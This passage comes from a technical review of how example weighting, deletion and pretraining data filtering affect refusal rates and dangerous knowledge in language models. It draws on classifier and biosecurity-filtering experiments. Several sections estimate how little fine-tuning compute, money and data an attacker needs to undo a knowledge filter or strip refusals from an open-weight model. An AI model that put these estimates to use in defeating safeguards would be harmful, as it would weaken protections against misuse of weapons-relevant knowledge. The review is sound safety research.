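r = 5w/(5w + 95)

If a training set contains 100 identical prompts and 5 of the answers are refusals, the best-fitting refusal rate with equal weights is 5%. Weighting each refusal 19 times as heavily as each other answer raises that rate to 50%. Further training does not undo the change, because any other rate has a higher weighted loss. Extra capacity does not undo it either, because the model cannot tell from identical prompts which answer comes next.

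| Change to the data | Best-fitting refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Weight of 19 on refusals | 50% |
| Weight of 100 on refusals | 84% |
| Delete 90 of the 95 compliant answers | 50% |
| Delete 94 of the 95 compliant answers | 83% |
| Delete all 95 compliant answers | 100% |

Weights become inefficient at the high refusal rates that safety requires, because reaching 99% would take a weight of 1,881. Deleting the compliant answers can raise the rate to 100%, but if the filter misses just one, the rate falls to 83%. Replacing the compliant answers with refusals would also remove the conflict.

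Thrampoulidis's theory explains how this permanent effect can coexist with the fading described earlier. The solution has two parts. One stays finite, and in it the difference between two tokens' scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. In the refusal example, that difference is ln(5/95), or about −2.9, without weights. A weight of 19 makes it 0. The other part grows without limit and drives down the probability of tokens that never follow the context. Its final direction depends on which tokens occur, not how often, so positive weights do not change it.

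Two recent experiments with language models roughly support the frequency rule, at least when the two answers are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 48.8% of the two solutions' combined probability. The figure was 49.3% for solutions of equal length. The learning curves had already leveled off, so the near-even split was not temporary.

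But when the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59%, even though it was no more common in the data. So a model can depart from the training frequencies when one kind of answer is easier to predict than the other.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a similar split after fine-tuning. Four pretrained models learned two conflicting answers to the same factual prompts and gave them nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.40 each for a Llama model and 0.37 each for a Qwen model. Without a conflict, the models gave the answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. Neither experiment varied the weights, so the results support the mechanism but don't directly test the 19-times calculation.

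The optimizer may also change how often a model refuses. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) found that a small language model with 2,048 tokens, when trained with Adam or related optimizers, gave rare tokens less probability than their frequency in the training data. If the same happens in large models, a refusal that begins with an unusual word could occur less often than expected.

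*Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (Kannan, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google speech recognizer trained on 33 million recordings in nine Indian languages. Many recordings were short queries, such as a film title or a doctor's name, that could belong to several languages and had a different correct spelling in each, so training examples could conflict. Sampling the languages with fewer recordings more often reduced the average word error rate from 48.2% to 43.2%, and the rate for Urdu, which had the fewest, from 70.1% to 48.1%.

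Kannan and colleagues then added a label to each input that identified the language. The average error fell to 22.8%, and repeating the smaller languages, which had helped before, now raised it to 24.9%. With the extra sampling, those languages reached their lowest error sooner, but that error was never lower than without it. This fits the theory well except at the end of training, where the theory predicts no difference but the repeated languages did worse because the model overfitted them.

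### Pretraining and small-set fine-tuning

None of these theorems covers a language model of ordinary size, so applying them to pretraining and fine-tuning is a matter of inference. The two stages differ on every condition that matters:

| Condition | Pretraining | Fine-tuning on a small set |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | One or a few for most documents | Usually a few, sometimes many |
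| Different continuations of the same context | Common | Rare if every prompt is distinct |
| Capacity to fit all the data | Far too little | Probably enough |
| Likely effect of weights | Lasting | Strong at first, may fade |

In pretraining, a model cannot fit everything, so giving one kind of text more weight leaves less capacity for the rest. The effect can be abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and varied their share. Below a critical share, the models memorized almost none of the biographies, even with extensive training. Above it, they quickly memorized many more. Larger models could learn from mixtures in which smaller ones memorized very little. If dangerous knowledge behaves like these biographies, reducing its share could keep a small model, but not a larger one, from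 learning it.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset comes closer to the conditions under which weights lose their effect, but ordinary runs may end before that happens. When O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, the loss on held-out data was lowest after about two passes. With more passes, the models began to overfit, judged quality did not improve, and general instruction-following got worse. A developer who selects models by held-out loss would therefore stop early for reasons unrelated to weights. Weights are more likely to lose their effect in runs with many passes, such as those on long reasoning examples.

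There is some direct evidence that sampling rates matter in fine-tuning. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) found that repeating selected examples from a mathematics training set improved language models' scores on several tests, including tests unlike the training problems. The experiment measured mathematical ability, which may respond differently to repeated examples than refusal or character traits do.

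Refusal does not fit clearly into either column of the table. Harmful requests in a fine-tuning set are usually similar but worded differently, and some may be paired with refusals and others with compliant answers. Early in training, a model may treat similar requests as one prompt with conflicting answers, so the weights would shift its overall refusal rate. With more passes over the data, it can memorize the answer to each request, and the answers no longer conflict. Its response to a new harmful request then depends on how it generalizes, which these theorems do not determine.

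## Experiments on image and text classifiers

Doubts about example weights in neural networks go back largely to a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton. They wanted to find out whether the maximum-margin theorem for linear models also applies to ordinary neural networks. They tested classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so they could train more than a hundred of them far past the point of fitting all the data.

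### Cats, dogs and 1,000 passes

Byrd and Lipton trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each animal from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tried 17 class weightings, in powers of two, ranging from counting each dog image 256 times as much as a cat image to the reverse. They trained each network for 1,000 passes through the data and repeated every setting with nine random starting points.

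They then counted how many test images each network labeled as dogs. Early in training, that share depended strongly on the weights, but after 1,000 passes it had no clear relationship to them. The same was true of photographs from the other eight classes, such as trucks, which the network also had to label as cats or dogs. These photographs are a useful check because neither label is correct for them, whereas two accurate networks will agree about most cats and dogs whatever weights they were trained with.

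On average, the differently weighted networks agreed on 82% of test labels, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. For the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. The two figures in each pair aren't quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton based the first on a majority vote of the nine networks at each setting, which averages out much of the random variation, and the second on single networks. It is therefore safer to conclude that even enormous weights had no large, lasting effect than that they mattered less than the random start.

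The result held for cars and trucks, with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and with 5% of the images deliberately mislabeled. Because every photograph was different, the network could memorize each wrong label separately, and the wrong labels did not create the kind of conflict that makes the effect of weighting permanent.

### Three passes or a hundred

Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment on text with BERT, a 2018 language model that doesn't generate text. They fine-tuned it to detect whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded here too, but very slowly. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model labeled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4.

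The image networks were also slow, and their predictions began to converge only long after they had classified every training image correctly. In a test with all ten classes, some networks needed up to 200 passes through the training data before their accuracy stabilized, whereas an earlier study of weighting on the same images had stopped after 10.

This limits how far the finding applies in practice. When a developer fine-tunes BERT for three passes, the importance weights still have most of their effect, and the fading that Byrd and Lipton observed appeared after about 30 times as many passes. A more realistic problem is that the effect depends on when training stops. A weight that gives the right balance after three passes may be too weak after ten, so a developer who trains for longer would have to choose the weight again.

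### Regularization and deletion

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect even after 1,000 passes. Byrd and Lipton attribute this to the penalty preventing the unlimited parameter growth on which the maximum-margin result depends. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the network's units at each step, doesn't restrict that growth, and with dropout the effect faded as before. The L2 result is hard to use, however, because the effect of a weight of 16 also depends on the size of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose a penalty that would produce the intended effect.

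In a deeper image network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, the weights still affected predictions after 1,000 passes. Removing batch normalization made the effect disappear. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why, since the parameters of the final layer still grew large. BERT uses a different kind of normalization, and the weights' effect still faded.

The most important contrast for safety work is between weighting and deletion. Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class and then reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. For example, if they kept one cat in four, each dog counted a quarter as much. The two changes should cancel out according to the importance-weighting formula, but the networks still labeled more images as the larger class, including random noise and photographs of things other than cats and dogs. Deletion therefore had a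 lasting effect that weighting did not undo, and here the effect was harmful because the deletion had created the imbalance.

### Accuracy on the worst group

Other researchers asked whether weighting could repair a model that does well on average but badly on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used three data sets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

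- Waterbirds contains pictures of water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model sorts by hair color. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 images.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. In 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

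The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model is least accurate on. Sagawa and colleagues tried to raise it with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which shifts weight throughout training toward the group with the highest loss.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
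| Group DRO, run to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When the networks fitted nearly all their training data, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. Early stopping made group DRO far more effective, but lowered its average accuracy by 0.6 points on MultiNLI, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.2 on Waterbirds. A strong L2 penalty worked about as well on the two image tasks but did not help BERT on MultiNLI. Neither early stopping nor the L2 penalty does much without group DRO, and early stopping alone left the model wrong about almost every bird in the worst Waterbirds group.

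A year later, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied the size of the network instead. They weighted the CelebA images so that each group had equal influence. The smallest network, which could not fit all its training data, misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Large networks that fit all the data misclassified more than 60%. The researchers then deleted images at random until all four groups had 1,387 each, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on the remaining images misclassified only 15.1% of the worst group, and its average error was about the same as the small weighted network's.

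Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favors whichever solution requires less memorization. Suppose 1,000 bird pictures have a matching background and 20 do not, and the bird is too unclear to identify in one picture out of ten. A network that relies on the background has to memorize 20 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize about 102. Reweighting the pictures changes neither number. But if a developer deletes 980 of the matching pictures, relying on the background still requires memorizing 20 exceptions, while relying on the bird requires memorizing only about 4. In a simplified linear setting where fewer than 1 in 2,000 examples are exceptions, Sagawa and colleagues prove that a large enough model can misclassify at least two thirds of the group it classifies worst, even with reweighting.

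These comparisons used a limited range of training settings. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each one five times. It also added CivilComments, in which a model labels online comments as toxic or not. Reweighting here means sampling the small groups more often. The last column gives the average for runs with a weak penalty and no early stopping.

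| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Weakly regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

With careful tuning, reweighting and subsampling were almost equally good. Without regularization, reweighting lost 12 points and was only slightly better than ordinary training, while subsampling lost 1.5 points. Part of reweighting's success may come from leaving out majority data, since after three passes on CelebA, repeated sampling has included only 44% of the majority images.

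Tuning also required group labels, because the researchers chose settings by checking accuracy on each group in a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, reweighting lost 17.2 points and subsampling lost 10.4. A developer who can't identify the harmful examples in the validation data would face the same problem.

### Later work on balance

More recent experiments complicate the advice to delete data rather than reweight it. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes without using group labels and trained newer networks until they fitted the data. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training continued under both weighting and repeated sampling, until it was no better than with no balancing. The theory of fading weights would predict much the same curve, but LaBonte and colleagues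 attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the model sees the few examples in the rarest group so often that it memorizes them.

Deleting examples to equalize the classes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The dataset has more than three times as many land birds as water birds, so this method removed over two thirds of the land birds, including most of the few pictured on water. Deleting only part of the larger class and then sampling the smaller one more often outperformed either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

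Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested the maximum-margin explanation directly in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They retrained only the last layer, which is linear, as the theorem requires. After ten times the usual number of steps, the layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin solution, and a group's margins predicted its test accuracy poorly. The balance of groups in the retraining data predicted it much better. Retraining tended to improve on the original model only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original training data. So training may not reach the theorem's maximum-margin solution in practice, even for a single linear layer.

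Giving every group the same total weight is not always best. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) introduces a method that learns a separate weight for each example. It reports that the best models were trained with weights that varied within groups and added up to different totals across groups.

Among the follow-ups, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers the clearest lesson for filtering. For each of many subgroups, the researchers built 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, with the subgroup's share rising from 0% to 100%. Changing the share barely affected some models. A chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning set contained none of them or only them. But a skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning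 set contained none from that source.

The best predictor of which case would apply was how differently the pretrained model represented the two subgroups internally, among examples with the same label. A subgroup's rarity in the earlier training data and the model's initial accuracy on it did not predict this. Alloula and colleagues prove part of the link to internal representations for a frozen network. If the two sets of representations differ by at most ε (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), changing the mix can alter accuracy on a subgroup by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and no overall change, the limit is 4 percentage points.

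The pattern also held in experiments that trained whole networks, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. It correctly predicted results for two large radiology models, where balancing the data by camera view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three points and balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

This suggests that a safety filter could fail when a model represents the deleted examples much like the remaining ones, because the model can still learn the same behavior from those that remain. However, Alloula and colleagues tested only two-way classification and left general-purpose language models to future work.

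### From labels to generated text

Of the three safety targets, refusal is closest to what these experiments measured, because the model chooses between two broad responses. The comparison is still loose, because CivilComments tests whether a model recognizes toxic text, and a model that does this perfectly can still write toxic text.

Broader traits have much less in common with these classification tasks. Deleting cat examples makes a classifier favor dogs because it has only two labels to choose from, but deleting reckless financial advice doesn't favor any particular alternative, and the model may fall back on something it learned in pretraining. The group experiments also started from known group labels, while a safety filter has to guess which examples are responsible for a trait.

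Direct evidence from language model pretraining now conflicts with Byrd and Lipton's finding. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics, with the same data in the same order, raised the score on a test of school mathematics problems from 27.67% to 38.59%. The score on a broad knowledge exam also rose, from 31.40% to 32.27%, but each figure comes from a single run, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

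The effect also did not fade with more training. Automatically adjusted weights produced a gain in mathematics of 12 points at 30 billion tokens and nearly 14 at 120 billion, although the longer run also used a different optimizer. *Upsample or Upweight?* found in its translation experiments that weighting a small language more heavily eventually gave the same validation loss as sampling it more often, but took longer.

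Both studies gave extra weight to material the developers wanted the model to learn. Neither tested whether a low weight can keep a model from learning something dangerous.

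## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge is to delete the documents that contain it before pretraining. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers can't monitor how people use them, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove their refusals. Removing refusals can't expose knowledge the model never learned, although someone with the right data can still teach it to the model.

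### How a pretraining filter works

Pretraining sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so screening them all with a large model would be too expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that relies mainly on a plain word search. They targeted proxy knowledge for biological weapons, meaning biology related to the threat but fairly harmless in itself.

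A language model first listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject. A program searched the whole training set for those terms. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining set, and flagged the rest for a classifier. The classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents, estimated the probability that a flagged document belonged to the target subject. The filter deleted documents that scored above a chosen threshold and returned the others to the training set. Because the classifier ran only on flagged documents, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

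The last step is to train a new model from scratch, since a filter can't affect a model that has already been trained on the documents. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens.

### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

The threshold determines which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose a training set has 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the word search flags 80,000, including 990 of the dangerous ones. The developer can delete everything flagged or let a classifier choose. With invented but plausible figures, the options look like this:

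| What the filter deletes | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents deleted | Dangerous share of deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything flagged | 10 | 79,010 | 1% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 30 | 15,000 | 6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 100 | 4,000 | 18% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 300 | 500 | 58% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless documents it checks, but dangerous documents are so rare that the filter deletes more than four harmless documents for every dangerous one. Raising the threshold spares most of these harmless documents but triples the number of dangerous ones that get through.

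O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted more than necessary. Their stronger filter removed every document the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. Their weaker filter removed the same pretraining documents but used the classifier on the midtraining data, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

Missed documents are a good reason for greater concern, because removing about half of the targeted material achieved very little in one experiment. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with 800 million parameters and tried to remove knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language. In that experiment, only half of the training data had labels, and the filter treated the unlabeled half as harmless. The models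 predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels. When the classifier was good to begin with, even a small rise in its error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold to delete more text, because large models can still learn other subjects from what remains. But more aggressive filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

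A classifier's test score doesn't reliably predict how well it will filter training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares six classifiers for finding material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best, a large model following written instructions, scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole training set was too expensive, so the researchers tried it as a second check on the small one. Models trained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher on questions about dangerous material than models trained on unfiltered data. Language models had written the test documents, and Chen and colleagues suspect that these differed too much from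 real pretraining documents for the test scores to carry over.

### What the filtered models no longer know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of the WMDP exam, but found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. So they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also tested 1,076 questions in a second format, in which they give the model each option separately and compare the probabilities it assigns.

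The filtered models scored at about chance in the second format. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering worked less well there than circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, physical common sense and reading comprehension. This selective loss provides much of the evidence that a random-removal baseline would, since deleting 8% of documents at random should affect all subjects about equally.

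The effect in Anthropic's experiment was smaller. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% expected by chance, and the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, so the result gives only limited evidence about models that have much more.

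Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news story about a war may contain two sentences on a disease, and a document filter must keep or remove the whole story. Their classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model received no gradient for predicting them, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of 0. In the other, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens.

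Token filtering worked better than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. After further training to answer exam questions, the token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. It scored slightly below the unfiltered model in biology and about the same in other subjects.

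The 7,000-fold figure corresponds to a much smaller change in loss, because loss falls very slowly as computing power rises. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, a 7,000-fold reduction in C raises the loss by a factor of 7,000^0.05, or about 1.56, and a 30-fold reduction raises it by a factor of about 1.19. Token filtering is still clearly the stronger method, but the gap in how well the models predict is far smaller than the gap between 7,000 and 30.

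### Larger models

Three groups found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same from 50 million to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. They suggest that a larger model also learns the specifics of each subject, which it can't do for a subject that has been filtered out.

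The third group worked with proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model learns to predict words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and then tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations, using the correlation between predicted and measured effects. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised this correlation by the following amounts:

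| Proteins | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.23 | +0.23 |

The filter was therefore selective, and its effect grew with model size. The filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A large filtered model can do better on the removed subject than a small unfiltered one, so a developer who needs to keep knowledge below a fixed level can't rely on a widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

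The results also varied a lot between viral families, which the average does not show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the total loss in predicting viral sequences, and they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had worsened.

Nobody has shown that the trend continues in the largest models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that it reverses, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether larger models need more complete filtering, since they learn more from each example.

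### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on biology text like the text they had filtered out would restore the dangerous knowledge. They report that the filtered models remained substantially resistant over as many as 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material.

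Maiwald and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion about protein models. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences brought the filtered models to the level of unfiltered ones at every size. The most expensive model to fine-tune, with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. This used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Restoring the viral ability made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

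These two findings seem to contradict each other, but the amounts of computing involved are similar. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so O'Brien and colleagues' longest test used about

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The largest protein model recovered after 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations. Maiwald and colleagues called their filter fragile because 80 dollars was enough to undo it, while O'Brien and colleagues called theirs resistant because it lasted more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars. They also describe the 10,000 steps as the amount needed to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models withstood that many.

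### Why the durability results differ

An attacker needs suitable data as well as computing. For proteins, most of that data is already in public databases, though Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of finding and preparing the sequences in their estimate. Text about weapons is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP exams and documents, which contain only proxy material, cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous data to require more expertise. If so, data may be a far larger obstacle than computing, although O'Brien and colleagues did not test how good the data has to be.

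GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also argues that filtering slows an attacker but doesn't stop one when both the weights and the missing data are public. Its example is Evo 2, an open-weight genome model whose developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In one study the paper cites, fine-tuning restored part of what the filter had removed.

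The choice of measure can matter even more than access to data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data for models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

| Safeguard at about 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
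|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth of what the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Those models were larger and had trained on far more text, but the choice of measure is probably a major reason for the difference. A model can lower its average loss on medical papers by quickly learning their stock phrases and common terms, while an exam question usually depends on a particular fact. Glarou and Jaggi's own results show that the two measures can give different results. Even after they fine-tuned the suppressed model well past the point where it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, it still did worse than the filtered model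 on medical exam questions.

The choice of measure also affects how filtering compares with unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. Using the same measure as Glarou and Jaggi, Rathi and Radford found that a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as an unlearned one, while a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues, using exam scores, found that document filtering outlasted safeguards of this type by more than a factor of ten. Anthropic's experiment did not test this, because Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work.

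The subject matter may also explain some of the difference. After the protein filter, fine-tuning on non-viral proteins alone restored part of the largest model's ability to predict viral mutations, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting level on one benchmark and 33% on another. Some of the missing ability evidently depends on general patterns that can be learned from permitted data. In *Deep Ignorance*, unrelated text did not help the model recover specific facts about biology. The comparison is loose, however, since non-viral proteins are much closer to viral ones than Wikipedia is to specialist virology.

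It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning as a share of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. Part of this difference arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the same amount of fine-tuning became a smaller share of it, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text. But the larger protein models also needed more tokens in absolute terms, because the filter had left them further behind. By contrast, Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at about 1 billion.

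### Going further than deletion

The strongest safeguard in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison combined deleting documents with training the model to predict some of them worse. Once every 50 pretraining steps, they added a step that raised the loss on these documents. This is close to giving them a negative weight in the weighting formula.

The added steps made the filter about 20 times harder to undo at 1 billion parameters, compared with 3 times at 113 million. They reduced general ability only slightly, with the largest model's loss on ordinary text just 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. Its loss on biology questions rose more, as expected given how close biology is to medicine. Even so, undoing the filter took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so it would not seriously hinder a determined attacker with the right text.

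O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false information about biological threats during midtraining, expecting this to make the models more resistant to tampering than filtering alone did. Instead, the false documents often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The researchers suspect that the documents' biology vocabulary helped the models guess answers, even though the facts were wrong.

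### Missing knowledge and willingness to help

A model trained on filtered data may still use the missing information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages without a person supplying them.

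Circuit breaking made the models worse at using biology text supplied in the prompt, so it complements filtering. Models with both safeguards did better across the range of attacks than models with either one alone. But no defense in the study withstood an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in a filtered model's ability to use supplied information, if the model runs only on the developer's servers. The developer could give the model access to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.

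Refusal tests can't show whether filtering has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement points out that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help anyone make one, even if it never refuses. Such a model could comply with every harmful request in a test, and so have a 100% attack success rate, while giving useless answers.

Filtering can affect how well later refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

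Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the token-filtered model because it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could therefore use this approach to make a model refuse a whole subject, but probably not to make it refuse one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

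Filters that target behavior have a weaker record than filters that target knowledge. Casper and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that removing whole scientific or technical fields can produce durable safeguards, while removing toxic text or examples of compliance with harmful requests generally does not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can learn a laboratory technique only from the few documents that describe it, but can be toxic or overly compliant without any precise knowledge.

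## Changing a model's dispositions through pretraining data

Developers also edit pretraining data to change how a model will behave as an assistant, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or which values guide its choices. Later post-training can hide or undo the effect of these edits. Experiments since 2025 mostly show that adding suitable text to pretraining changes behavior more than deleting bad text does. Their results conflict on when to add it and how well the effect survives further training.

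### Safety Pretraining, step by step

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They tested five changes to this text, adding each to the ones before:

- Filtering kept only text with a score of 0.
- Rephrasing brought back text with scores of 1 to 3, after a language model had rewritten it to keep the facts and explain the harm. One rewrite turned a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child.
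- Refusal dialogues, based on text with scores of 4 and 5, showed a speaker declining a harmful request and giving the reason.
- Moral education turned those dialogues into articles about why the requests were harmful.
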